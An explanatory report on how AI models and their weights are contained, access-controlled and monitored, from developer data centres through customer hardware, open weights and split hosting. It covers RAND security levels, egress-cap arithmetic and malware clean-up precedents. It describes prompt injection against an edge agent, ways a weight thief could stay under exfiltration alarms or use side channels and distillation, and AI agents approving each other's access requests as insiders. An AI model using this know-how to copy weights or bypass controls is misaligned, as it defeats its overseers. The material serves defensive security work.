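# Containing and monitoring AI systems as they move from data centres to distributed hosts

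## What containment, access control and monitoring mean for AI

Containing an AI system means limiting where it can go and what it can access. Monitoring it means tracking what it does closely enough that someone can step in. Both were fairly easy while the most capable models ran only in data centres, because the company in charge held the model, knew the users and kept the logs. Models now also run on customers' premises, on personal computers and on any machine whose owner downloads one. In December 2026, Amazon announced in *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) that customers could run Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, inside their own data centres. Each such move changes who can see the system, alter it or switch it off.

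### One request, from user to output

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them against examples. Anyone who has a usable copy of the weights can run the model. Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs. An agent is a model connected to tools, so that its outputs become actions such as running code or sending messages. A host is the computer, or group of computers, on which a model or agent runs.

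Codex CLI, a programming agent from OpenAI that users install on their own machines, shows how the parts fit together. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), follows a request through the agent. Suppose a laptop user asks for a diagram in the README, the file that introduces a software project.

1. The program on the laptop assembles a package of text: standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the folders and network connections open to the agent, the current folder, and the user's message.
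2. It sends the package to OpenAI's servers, which arrange it into a prompt and convert the prompt into tokens, whole numbers that stand for pieces of text.
3. The servers run inference. They compute new tokens from the prompt and the weights, and turn these back into text.
4. The result is either a final answer or a request for a tool, such as a command that displays the README. If it is a tool request, the program runs the command on the laptop, adds the result to the earlier text and sends everything back.
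5. Inference and tool use alternate, possibly hundreds of times, until the model produces a message for the user.

Often the message matters less than the files that have changed on the laptop in the meantime.

This request used two hosts. The weights stayed in the data centre, while the commands ran on the laptop, with whatever files and passwords they could access there. The actions are therefore distributed over as many machines as the program has users, while the weights remain in the data centre.

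The split determines who can intervene. OpenAI's servers receive every prompt and every tool result that the program passes back, and the company can halt the work by refusing the next inference request. It cannot undo a command that has already run, and any process that the command left on the laptop will keep running. The laptop's owner can close the program at any time but cannot read or alter the weights.

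Both the provider and the user's laptop keep records. For Claude Code, a comparable agent, Anthropic's *Data usage* lists a standard retention period of 30 days for commercial customers, with an option to retain nothing, and five years for consumers who let the company train on their data. The laptop also keeps unencrypted transcripts for 30 days unless the user changes the setting. Some safeguards also depend on the laptop, where the user controls them. For example, Claude Code checks a site's name against a blocklist that Anthropic maintains before fetching a web page, but the user can turn this check off with one line in a settings file.

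A user can also change where the model runs, because a setting in Codex CLI determines which server receives the inference requests, and any server with the same interface will work. The user could point the program at an open-weight model running on the same laptop. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of such a model. The agent program and its tools would stay the same, but OpenAI would no longer see or control anything.

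### Three kinds of control

Containment means limiting both where a model's weights can go and what the running system can reach. Access control means setting and enforcing rules on who may use a model, alter it or read its weights. Monitoring means collecting and examining evidence of what a model or agent is doing, so that someone can act on it. A well-run data centre has all three, but each can exist without the others, so the presence of one does not show that the others are in place.

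An open-weight model on an office computer with no network connection, no password and no logging is contained, but it has no access control or monitoring. The running system can't reach anything beyond that machine. Anyone who sits down at the computer can use or change the system, and there will be no record of what they did.

Access control without containment or monitoring is fairly common in the market for hosted models. Many companies run the same open-weight models and sell access over the internet, and *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) documents how much their services differ, down to the "safety wrappers" around the model. Such a company can require an account, and *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that it can limit or block any user. If it keeps no records and screens nothing, access control is all it has, since anyone can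 still download the weights and customers can connect the outputs to whatever tools they like.

Monitoring alone records misuse without preventing it. Ollama, a program for running downloaded models, accepts commands over a network. Some commands return text. Others, which *OllamaDrama* (2026) lists, copy weights to and from remote stores or delete them. If an owner exposes all these commands to the internet without a password and logs every request, a stranger can still delete the model, and the log will show only that it happened. *OllamaDrama* describes a decoy server that deliberately relies on monitoring alone to measure attacks on exposed machines.

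How much anyone can monitor depends heavily on where inference happens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists where a system's operator can look for trouble: the hardware, the users' interactions, the inputs and outputs, the model's internal computations, and its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many models write out before answering. The internal computations are visible only at the host that runs inference. The full chain of thought may also stay there. In Bolin's example, the laptop receives a short summary of the model's reasoning and an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. If the weights move to the laptop, its owner can inspect everything, and the developer sees only what the owner sends.

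### The weights and the running agent

Containment can mean preventing anyone from copying a model's weights, or limiting which files, programs, network addresses and accounts a running agent can reach. A measure that does one may do nothing for the other.

A model's weights are a file, sometimes a very large one. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so a theft can go unnoticed, and the copy runs without the filters, user accounts and logs that surrounded the original. An agent's reach depends on its permissions, which the host's administrator can narrow while the agent is still working.

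Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, which concerns models that run in places like factories and hospitals, distinguishes between protecting a model's weights and limiting its actions. A factory might keep the weights in memory that even the machine's administrator cannot read. An attacker could still plant an instruction in a document that the model will process (prompt injection), causing the agent to send a harmful command to the equipment through an account it is authorised to use. Memory protection would keep the weights secure but would not prevent this harm, so Microsoft calls for separate limits on the agent's actions.

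The opposite combination is just as easy to build. An open-weight model, which anyone can copy, can run inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that gives the agent one folder and no network access. Bengio and colleagues regard sandboxing as a way to make agents much easier to oversee, though it suits some applications badly because they have to act directly on the outside world. A sandbox also covers only what its builder put inside it. In Codex CLI, for example, it covers the program's own tool for running commands, but tools that users add from elsewhere, usually through a connection standard called MCP, must enforce their own limits.

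Containing an agent overlaps with protecting model weights when the agent can reach the storage that holds its own or another model's weights. A gap in the agent's limits is then also a way to copy those weights.

### Four hosting arrangements

Who can do what to a model depends mostly on where inference runs and who administers the machines. In the table below, "closed weights" means that only the developer and companies under contract to host the weights may read or copy them.

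| Arrangement | Who can read the weights | Who can see the prompts | Who can change the model | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-controlled data centre or cloud | The developer, and possibly a cloud company that holds a copy | Whichever company runs inference; the developer only if it runs inference or receives the data | The developer; customers only through whatever retraining service it offers | The company that runs inference, for one user or for all |
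| Closed weights on a customer's hardware | The developer; by design, not the customer | The customer; by design, not the developer | The developer, by supplying a new version | The customer, by switching off; the developer, by withholding the decryption key, if the site is connected |
| Downloaded open weights | Anyone | Whoever runs that copy | Anyone with a copy and enough computing power | Whoever runs a copy, for that copy only |
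| One model's computation split across many owners' machines | Each owner, for the part it holds; anyone, if the weights are open | The machine that takes in the text; perhaps others, in part | Each owner, for the part it holds | Each owner, for its own machine; possibly nobody for the whole |

A developer can lose sight of how people use its model even when the weights stay in a professional data centre. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells the same Claude models through two services, which Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* compares. In Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic runs the machines and processes the prompts, while AWS handles logins and billing. In Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs the machines and processes the prompts. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Bedrock copies a developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer sees neither the logs nor the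 prompts. The developer can regain some of this information by contract. AWS's *Data retention* describes a setting that lets AWS share prompts and outputs with the developer, and some models are available only to customers who accept it.

When a closed-weight model runs on a customer's hardware, the developer wants to keep the weights private and the customer wants to keep its data private. In a design published by the chip maker NVIDIA, the weights arrive encrypted, and a separate service releases the key only after the customer's machine proves, through signed evidence from its hardware, that it is running approved software. Inference takes place in protected memory, and the developer does not see the inputs or outputs. This is the vendor's account of how its product should work, and it does not establish how well the protection would hold up against a determined owner. Microsoft also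 warns that disconnected sites cannot rely on live revocation, the remote withdrawal of permission, which limits the developer's power to stop the model.

Amazon's version of on-premises Claude divides the roles differently. The customer supplies the building and the power, but AWS installs and runs the machines, so the customer is not the administrator. Prompts stay on the customer's premises, and Amazon says that neither its own operators nor the developer can access them during inference. Filling in the table requires knowing who holds the administrator's account as well as whose building the model sits in.

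Open weights are the hardest case to control once downloaded, because nobody can recall them. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual misuse, but copies that people have already saved or reposted survive. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that after release a developer cannot decide who gets access, watch what they do or roll the model back, and that a fix reaches only the people who choose to install it. Z.AI, a company that releases such models itself, helped write the framework.

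People who are free to run a model may lack the hardware to do so. Solaiman and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, needed at least eight data-centre graphics chips, which together cost about $200,000 before the servers, while a small model derived from one by the Chinese developer DeepSeek could run on a personal computer. People without the hardware for a large model can rent bare machines and run it themselves, which leaves them in control of the software, the logs and the off switch. If they instead pay another organisation to run it, that organisation sees their prompts and can cut off their access, although they can then use the same model through a competitor.

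The remaining arrangement splits a single model among machines that belong to different people. A model works in layers, each of which passes its results to the next, so one machine can hold the first few layers, another the next few, and so on. Each owner can read and alter the layers on their own machine, and an alteration affects every answer that passes through them. The owner of the machine that takes in the text can read it. The other machines receive long lists of numbers computed from the text, which are unreadable at a glance but are not encrypted unless someone has added encryption. Unplugging one machine stops the model only if no other machine holds the same layers, so a network that keeps spare copies may have no single owner who can shut it down. If the weights are open, anyone can already read the whole model, and splitting it mainly affects who sees the prompts and who can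 stop the model.

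## Confining a model inside a controlled data centre

A developer that keeps a model's weights in its own data centre can put several barriers between a thief and a usable copy. The number it needs depends on the attacker, and a data centre must be built quite differently to stop an intelligence agency with a thousand staff than to stop an amateur with a list of leaked passwords. Claiming that a model is secure therefore means little without saying which attackers it is secure against.

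### Five levels and the attackers behind them

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed about thirty specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, and drew up five security levels for protecting model weights. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker a system should withstand. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same five attackers to the theft of research ideas. The sizes in the table are rough upper limits.

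| Level | Attacker | Size of the operation | Some of the protections RAND adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Basic encryption, an access log, a guarded cloud data centre |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights on servers only, control of stray copies, hardware login keys |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access | Central storage, approval by several people, interfaces that resist copying |
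| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware caps on output, protected memory during use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | A completely separate network, supervised access for everyone |

The levels are cumulative, so SL4 includes everything in SL1 to SL3. RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another. If a developer uses SL4 encryption but forgets a copy of the model on an ordinary server, an attacker can steal the model by breaching that server.

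RAND's specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3, but they disagreed about fundamentals at the levels above. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The upper levels therefore rest much more on expert judgement than on any record of failed attacks. RAND offers them as a guide for security teams, not as a compliance standard.

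### Copies, buildings and staff

A defender starts by finding out where the weights are. Training saves frequent checkpoints, which are snapshots of the unfinished weights. Backups hold more copies, a researcher may put one on another server for an experiment, and every machine that serves users has the weights in memory. At SL2, RAND calls for the organisation to either block copies outside approved servers or search its network for them regularly. Without an inventory, the other layers protect only the copies the defender knows about. Signs that the inventory is incomplete include a search that finds an unlisted copy, or a log that records access to weights on a machine that should not have any.

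The inventory should also include the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that run models. If this memory isn't cleared between jobs, the next customer may be able to read remnants of the previous customer's data (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST).

Guards, locks and routine sweeps stop people from walking out with a disk or plugging in a device. Such a device can look as ordinary as the $180 USB cable RAND mentions, which gives an attacker full remote control of a computer. A missing drive, a broken seal or an unfamiliar gadget would reveal the breach. But some physical attacks leave no physical evidence. Computers give off faint radio signals and draw power in patterns that depend on their work, and an eavesdropper can record both without touching the machine.

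To defend against attackers of that kind, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for windowless rooms with radio shielding, filtered power and no wireless devices. Visitors enter through two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind an employee. If protected material is kept outside locked containers, guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes.

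Locked doors offer less protection against attacks through the baseboard management controller, a small computer on a server's motherboard that lets administrators restart the machine and change its start-up settings remotely. It works independently of the operating system. An attacker who takes it over gets much of what physical access would give, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that malicious code at this level can survive a reinstalled operating system or a new disk. Defenders can look for unexpected changes to this low-level software, but they need a trusted record of its earlier state for comparison.

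Staff are a harder problem because some of them need access to the weights. RAND's specialists agreed that insiders are a significant risk but disagreed sharply about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number is in the low tens, while others considered such a limit unnecessary or unworkable. Part of the dispute would be resolved if most researchers could work through an interface that never gives them the weights file.

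Two-person approval prevents any single employee, or a thief with one employee's password, from exporting the weights or changing the code that guards them. In stronger versions, each person holds part of a cryptographic key that works only when the parts are combined. The rule fails if two people collude or, less noticeably, if the second person approves every request without checking it. Warning signs in the log include operations with only one person's name on them, approvals that follow within seconds, and pairs that never change. Employees' loyalty is a weak substitute for the rule. RAND points out that a foreign recruiter can pose as anyone, and can tell an employee who wants more openness that helping would promote it.

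Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents among the insiders. Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force, the non-profit behind the SL5 standard, argues in the talk *Security* that developers should treat AIs in the data centre as a new type of insider threat. An agent that works under an employee's account can request access, and if another agent can approve the request, both steps of the two-person rule can happen without a person.

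### Encryption and separate networks

Encryption prevents anyone without the key from reading the weights on a stolen disk or in an intercepted transfer. It does not stop an attacker who can get the system to decrypt the weights, so the key store's logs are worth monitoring closely. A key request from an unfamiliar machine, or at an hour when no job was scheduled, may be the only visible sign of such an attack.

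The weights also have to be readable while a chip computes with them. A trusted execution environment, which is memory designed to shut out even the machine's administrator, reduces this exposure. RAND's specialists strongly favoured the technology, though RAND judged it unready for production use in mid-2024. In March 2026 Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. Memory isolation in NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depends on a protected area in a separate processor, and commercial designs do not account for physical attacks. An attacker might also combine individually authorised operations in a way that leaks the weights. Guards and locks can cover some of these gaps in the developer's own building, but not on a customer's premises.

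Separating networks removes an attacker's route from a compromised laptop or email account to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues' design has two nested areas. The outer one, the SL5 network, has no connection to any external network. Inside it are "Weight Enclaves", which hold the most sensitive models and the few systems that need direct access to their weights, such as those for training and inference. Only tested and signed code runs in an enclave, and nobody may program there interactively. AI models that write and run their own research experiments do so outside the enclaves, in confined environments.

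An attempt to connect to an outside address, or a device linking two networks that should be separate, would show that the barrier has failed or that someone is probing it. Even a complete air gap can be crossed by something a person carries in. RAND cites a press account of Stuxnet, the attack on Iran's nuclear programme, in which the attackers set up several front companies to get one mechanic with a USB device into the plant at Natanz.

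Training data and software also have to enter the data centre. Under the SL5 standard, all external data goes to a separate staging area, where automated tools screen it and people review whatever the tools flag. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is not enough to stop sophisticated attackers. The staging area still limits the damage from ordinary malicious files and gives investigators a record of what entered.

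### Egress limits and the arithmetic of theft

An egress limit caps how much data may leave a protected network in a given time. It matters when the layers described so far have failed to keep an attacker away from the weights and the attacker is ready to send them out. It works because the weights of a leading model are very large, while the answers it produces are small. Hardware should enforce the cap, so that an attacker who controls the servers cannot raise it.

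Take a model with one trillion parameters (individual weights) stored at one byte each. The file is 1 TB, or a trillion bytes.

| Outbound rate | Time to send 1 TB |
|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s, a fast network link | About 13 minutes |
| 4 MB/s | About 2.9 days |
| 1 MB/s | About 11.6 days |
| 40 KB/s | About 290 days |

A developer can't simply pick the bottom row, because the cap has to leave room for the model's answers. A public service that sends its users a million tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, needs a cap of at least 4 MB/s for those answers. An attacker who could use all of that bandwidth would have the weights in about 2.9 days.

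This partly explains a disagreement among RAND's specialists. Some thought output limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use. A model used by a few hundred researchers can have a tight cap with little disruption, but a busy public service needs a loose one. The size of the model matters just as much, since a 30 GB model can be copied out in about two hours at 4 MB/s. Thiergart and colleagues state openly that they assume the weights are much larger than the outputs, and they call for other controls where this is not the case.

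Models with different traffic should therefore not share an exit. The same developer might have an unreleased model whose internal users need only 10,000 tokens a second, or 40 KB/s. That model would take about 290 days to steal behind its own cap. Putting it behind the public service's cap would cut this to 2.9 days, and its users would gain nothing from the extra bandwidth.

The public service can be split across ten enclaves, each holding a full copy of the model and sending a tenth of the answers. Each enclave's cap then falls to 0.4 MB/s, and stealing the file from any one takes 29 days. An attacker inside all ten can take a different tenth of the file from each and finish in 2.9 days, the same as without the split. The split is therefore worthwhile only if the enclaves do not share administrators or software flaws, and it leaves the defender with ten copies to guard.

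Sending less data out of the enclave is often easier. The SL5 standard suggests removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave. If reasoning made up three quarters of the million tokens, the required data rate would drop to 1 MB/s, and the theft would take 11.6 days at that rate.

A cap only delays a theft, and someone has to stop it before it finishes. A theft at 4 MB/s that starts at six on a Friday evening ends on Monday afternoon, so weekend staff need the authority to close the link. This theft would be easy to notice, because the stolen data would crowd out every answer and users would complain. A more careful thief would wait for a quiet hour. When users need only 1 MB/s, the thief could take just under 3 MB/s without setting off an alarm that sounds only when traffic reaches the cap.

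A better alarm compares the bytes that leave with the answers that users received. If it reliably catches a discrepancy of 1 per cent of the 4 MB/s, the thief has to stay below 40 KB/s and needs about 290 days. The comparison has to use counts from outside the enclave, since an intruder on the inference servers could falsify the servers' own counts. The alarm can still miss data hidden inside the answers. Thiergart and colleagues therefore list traffic accounting and checks for hidden messages as additions to the hardware cap, which should hold even if both fail.

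An attacker may compress the weights before sending them out. A copy at half a byte per parameter takes half as long to send as one at a full byte, so the defender should base the calculation on the smallest copy that would still be useful. Research secrets are far smaller than weights. Thiergart notes in the same talk that they can be a couple of lines of code, which no workable cap would delay.

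The cap also limits only the links where it is installed. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), which addresses the related problem of how countries might verify each other's use of AI chips by intercepting network traffic, points out that the intercepting devices must catch all or almost all communication. Hidden channels through radio emissions or power use are usually slow. At one kilobit a second, sending 1 TB would take about 250 years. But sending a 256-bit decryption key would take about a quarter of a second, and the recipient could use it to decrypt a copy of the model stolen some other way.

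### An interface that returns outputs only

The last layer is the interface through which users send requests and receive outputs, with no command that returns the weights. RAND introduces this restriction for staff at SL3, with interfaces that offer only simple operations and contain as little code as possible, so a researcher can test a model without being able to copy it. At SL4, RAND no longer relies on software alone and calls for specialised hardware at every external interface.

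An attacker may get behind the interface by finding a prompt that causes the system to run code. Unexpected programs on an inference server would reveal this. Another attack, distillation, uses the interface as permitted. The attacker sends a very large number of questions and trains a cheaper model to imitate the answers. This can copy part of what the model can do even if the barrier around the weights is perfect. The outbound traffic consists of ordinary answers, so the signs are in the pattern of requests, such as long automated series from one customer or from many accounts that behave alike. Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging queries together with responses so that the operator can look for such patterns, and RAND limits how many requests one set of credentials can make. Finding misuse in those logs is a separate monitoring problem.

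### Building for the strongest attackers

A company can add many of the lower-level protections to an existing data centre, but this is not true at SL5, so the SL5 standard starts with the measures that take years to prepare. Version 0.1, a preliminary draft from March 2026, covers only these. The SL5 Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. A company cannot shield a building or redesign a chip in six months. Accelerator features take years to develop, and customers must request them before the design is finished. Vetting enough people for the most sensitive jobs is also slow.

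The standard is an overlay on NIST's general catalogue of security controls, listing what SL5 adds or changes. It leaves most existing high-security controls to later versions, along with measures aimed specifically at misaligned AI. The draft also leaves large questions open. Private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without government help. Long-distance links between sites may be impossible to secure against states, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers in series. Under the draft, each enclave stays in a single building, and staff carry any transfer above the egress cap on encrypted physical media. This might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, which companies are now connecting data centres to do. Guo and Tomlinson give Microsoft's dedicated fibre network as an example.

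RAND has since proposed a narrower kind of building. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), published in August, describes a facility that only runs models that have already been trained. The design has three main elements:

- Partitioning divides the system into separate parts, so that an intruder in one does not automatically reach the next.
- Data diodes are links that physically carry data in one direction only. An attacker cannot use an incoming link to send anything out.
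- Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check that the rules for exchanging messages between the parts meet their specification. The proof says nothing about a threat that the specification left out.

Even a confined service has to return answers, so it needs at least one outbound link, and the same egress calculations apply to that link as to any other.

Confinement makes a data centre harder to use day to day. RAND lists limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access as drawbacks, and recommends these facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a set of slides from a design exercise at which one of them represented RAND, describes a data centre that tolerates delays, works intermittently, runs custom equipment and has very few people on site. Comer and Young saw little further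 to gain from adding controls to a general-purpose data centre. The operator of a data centre like the one they describe could not install an urgent software fix over the network or call in the usual repair technician, and an agent that needs the open web would be of little use there.

In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was not currently possible. In its 2026 proposal, RAND says operators can build these facilities today with proven technology. Both can be right, because the newer design gives up much of what a public AI service needs, including the flexibility to change software quickly. The proposal is also still a design. RAND's next steps are detailed engineering and prototypes, so the claim so far rests on engineering argument rather than a finished building that has withstood an attack.

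Guo and Tomlinson's NIST draft, published in July 2026, is aimed at a much wider range of operators. It adapts earlier work on supercomputers and divides an AI data centre into four zones: computing, storage, entry for users and outside data, and administration. The zones mostly help operators work out where a control belongs. For example, the entry zone needs query logs and enough capacity to withstand a flood of requests, and someone must give final approval before a new model goes into public use. The draft mentions egress caps only briefly, as an option for some high-security sites, and gives no figure. It covers the computing environment and leaves buildings, power and cooling, supply chains and staff to related work, so an operator who followed all of it would still have no plan for several of the layers above.

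### What developers say, and what anyone has checked

By 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks that call for stronger security as models become more capable. RAND observed that such frameworks often defined their levels by the attackers a model should withstand, but did not yet include concrete plans for security measures. Later statements were more specific. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had introduced two-person approval for access to weights and limits on outbound bandwidth, mainly to protect against non-state attackers. Anthropic's account of its own controls covers the right layers, but outsiders cannot tell from it how tight the bandwidth limit is or whether anyone has tried to get around it.

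Security chiefs and engineers from Anthropic and OpenAI also contributed to the SL5 standard, which shows interest in the subject. According to the acknowledgements, contributors do not necessarily endorse the document. The acknowledgements do not indicate which controls the contributors' employers use.

Outside experts are cautious about current security levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels, which they describe as close to good industry practice. They think companies could probably begin their third level now. The policy institute IAPS judges in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that AI data centres are not on track to be secure against advanced state attackers. These opinions suggest roughly SL2, perhaps with parts of SL3, and well short of SL5, though this is an inference from careful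 wording rather than the result of an inspection.

An ordinary security certificate does not establish that a data centre can confine a model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that the most widely used standards were not designed with AI training in mind. More suitable standards are being developed, and the agenda of a July workshop held by NIST (2026) lists talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on the SL5 overlay.

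Until such standards exist and auditors apply them, a customer or regulator can ask for test results. RAND's SL3 includes test attacks by an elite external team with access to the system's design, and SL4 adds repeated automated and manual attempts to steal the weights. Under the SL5 standard, buyers test the protections on a sample of accelerators. To check egress limits, an auditor needs the size of the smallest usable copy of the weights, the cap on every exit, and the time staff took to notice and stop the last practice theft. If staff took longer than the copy would need to get out under those caps, the caps are too loose or the response is too slow.

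## How widely distributed software is controlled, and how AI models differ

A data centre's operator can inspect a server, patch it or turn it off, but the publisher of an ordinary program has no such access to its users' computers. Publishers have still found ways to fix, restrict and sometimes remove software on those computers, and researchers have measured how well several of these methods work. Their results are a fair starting point for controlling AI models on distributed hosts, though most of the differences between models and other software make models harder to control.

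### The publisher's tools

The most widely used tool is the signed update. The publisher uses a secret key to compute a signature for each new version. The copy on the user's machine holds a matching public key and installs the update only if the signature is valid. Someone who tampers with the download cannot forge a signature without the secret key. A valid signature shows who issued the file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't make anyone install the file or guarantee that the new version works.

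An updater can replace programs on the machine, so a flaw in it is serious. In *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE*, NewMaxx (2026) advised Windows users in May to turn off automatic updates for Ollama, a program for running downloaded models, because its updater had unfixed flaws that could let an attacker run code.

In a licence check, the program contacts the publisher's server, at every start or at intervals, to confirm that the copy is allowed to run. Remote disabling uses the same connection. The publisher marks a copy, an account or a device as withdrawn, and the program stops the next time it checks. Both methods rely on code on the owner's machine, which a skilled owner can remove, and both need a connection. A program that can run offline for a month lets a withdrawn copy run for that long, but if it can't run offline at all, a customer with a broken router loses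 the use of software they have paid for.

Strict licensing can also make patching worse. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, note that people with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates because they fear an update will disable their copy, even though Microsoft says unlicensed copies also receive security updates. They compared infections by Conficker, a worm that appeared in 2008, across some sixty countries. After adjusting for general technical development, countries with high piracy rates had about 5.5 times as many infections per vulnerable user at the peak as countries with low rates. This correlation is consistent with users of unlicensed copies turning off updates, but doesn't prove that this caused the difference.

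Publishers learn from crash and usage reports which versions of their software are running and what goes wrong. Users can often decline to send these reports, and a machine without a connection sends nothing until it reconnects. For example, when a NortonLifeLock security app detected a harmful app on a phone, it reported an anonymised device number, the country, the time, the harmful app's identity and the program that had installed it. It sent these reports only for customers who had agreed to share data.

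App stores are another point of control. A store can withdraw an app, which stops new installations from that store. Copies already on phones stay there unless the owner or the company behind the operating system removes them.

### How quickly fixes and removals take effect

The American telecoms company Verizon's yearly study of data breaches found that the median time for full patching rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 days in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). Organisations patched only 26 per cent of the flaws listed in a US government catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, down from 38 per cent, even though the owners of the affected machines have as strong a reason as anyone to patch them.

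Some of Verizon's data came from the security company Qualys, which counts instances, meaning one flaw on one machine. Abbasi (2026) reports in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that 35 per cent of instances were still open 28 days after the flaw entered the catalogue, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. About 47 million instances, or 9 per cent, had no near-term prospect of closing. The median instance still closed nine days after detection, so defenders had not become slower at individual fixes, but the number of instances had grown from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years.

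Qualys sells the kind of automation that Abbasi recommends, so the recommendation calls for more caution than the curve does. The data also covers organisations that look for flaws and track their repair, and a hobbyist with a model on a spare computer probably does neither.

The best measurements of app-store removal come from the NortonLifeLock reports. In *A Large-scale Temporal Measurement of Android Malicious Apps*, Shen, Vervier and Stringhini (2021) used detections from 11.7 million devices in 2019 and early 2020 to estimate how long each harmful app stayed in a store, based on the first and last times that phones were seen installing it. The average was 77 days on Google Play and 34 days on other stores.

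Harmful apps stayed on phones for an average of 20 to 24 days after the security app had warned the owner. Android lets security products run only as ordinary apps, so this one could not delete anything. Removal from one store did not always end distribution, since 3,553 harmful apps turned up in other stores, though they lasted a shorter time there than average. Backups also spread harmful apps. Samsung's transfer tool moved about 14,000 of them to 35,500 new Samsung phones, where they stayed for 93 days on average.

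### The Conficker and PlugX clean-ups

Removing malware from many machines is the closest precedent for withdrawing something that its holders may not know about or may not want to give up. The best-documented case is Conficker, which appeared in November 2008. Microsoft had already released a patch for the flaw Conficker used, but a third of machines still lacked it in January 2009.

Machines infected with the Conficker worm formed a botnet, a remotely controlled network. Each day the worm's code generated a list of 250 new internet domains, which the machines tried to contact for instructions. Researchers worked out the method from the code, so defenders could predict the domains. The Conficker Working Group's *Lessons Learned* (2010) describes an informal alliance of Microsoft, anti-virus companies, academics, the operators of domain registries and ICANN, the body that coordinates internet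 names. Its members registered or blocked the domains before the worm's author could use them. The author responded with a version that generated 50,000 domains a day, and two small errors by the group in March 2009 let the author update part of the network. Even so, the group cut most of the infected machines off from their controller.

Cleaning the infected machines was much less successful. The defenders' servers at the seized domains logged every infected machine that connected, and six years later they were still logging nearly a million, although the attackers had long since abandoned them. Asghari and colleagues found that infections in the median country fell by 37 per cent a year. At that rate, 99 per cent of infections disappear in about ten years. Conficker disabled Windows updates and popular anti-virus products, so the usual automatic repairs often could not remove it.

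Several countries had set up national centres that passed infection data to internet providers, which were meant to contact their customers. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that these countries cleaned up faster than others. Two North American providers that ran their own notification schemes told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated notices and others were soon reinfected after removing the worm. In many countries, infections declined more slowly than the use of the old Windows versions the worm infected, so the remaining infected machines belonged to people who upgraded later than most. Finland, however, has run a notification and clean-up scheme since 2005 and has had consistently low infection rates for years.

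Defenders took a more direct approach to PlugX, a spying tool that the US government attributes to hackers sponsored by China. In September 2023 Sekoia, a French security company, paid $7 to take control of the internet address that one version contacted for orders. According to The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries*, between 90,000 and 100,000 addresses contacted it each day. Sekoia found that it could reply with a command that made the malware delete itself. But this meant altering strangers' computers in countries with different laws, so Sekoia left the decision to national authorities.

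Security Affairs' *French authorities launch disinfection operation to eradicate PlugX malware from infected hosts* reported that the French authorities launched the operation on 18 July 2024 with help from Europol. Sekoia took only a week to build a portal where each country could select the networks to clean, but getting countries to use it was harder. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for the logs, 22 were interested in active removal and ten went through with it. The campaign sent 59,475 removal messages to 5,539 addresses.

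In the United States, the FBI tested the command to confirm that it did not disrupt the computers' legitimate functions or collect their contents. It then ran it under nine warrants, the first issued in August 2024 and the last expiring on 3 January 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*, the operation deleted the malware from about 4,258 computers and networks. The owners were typically unaware of the infection, and the FBI notified them through their internet providers.

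Even if the American and Sekoia totals do not overlap, they add up to about 9,800, roughly a tenth of the addresses that had called in on a typical day. The comparison is rough because one computer can use several addresses and several computers can share one. The command also could not reach networks without an internet connection or copies on USB drives, which could reinfect a cleaned machine.

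### Where AI models differ from ordinary software

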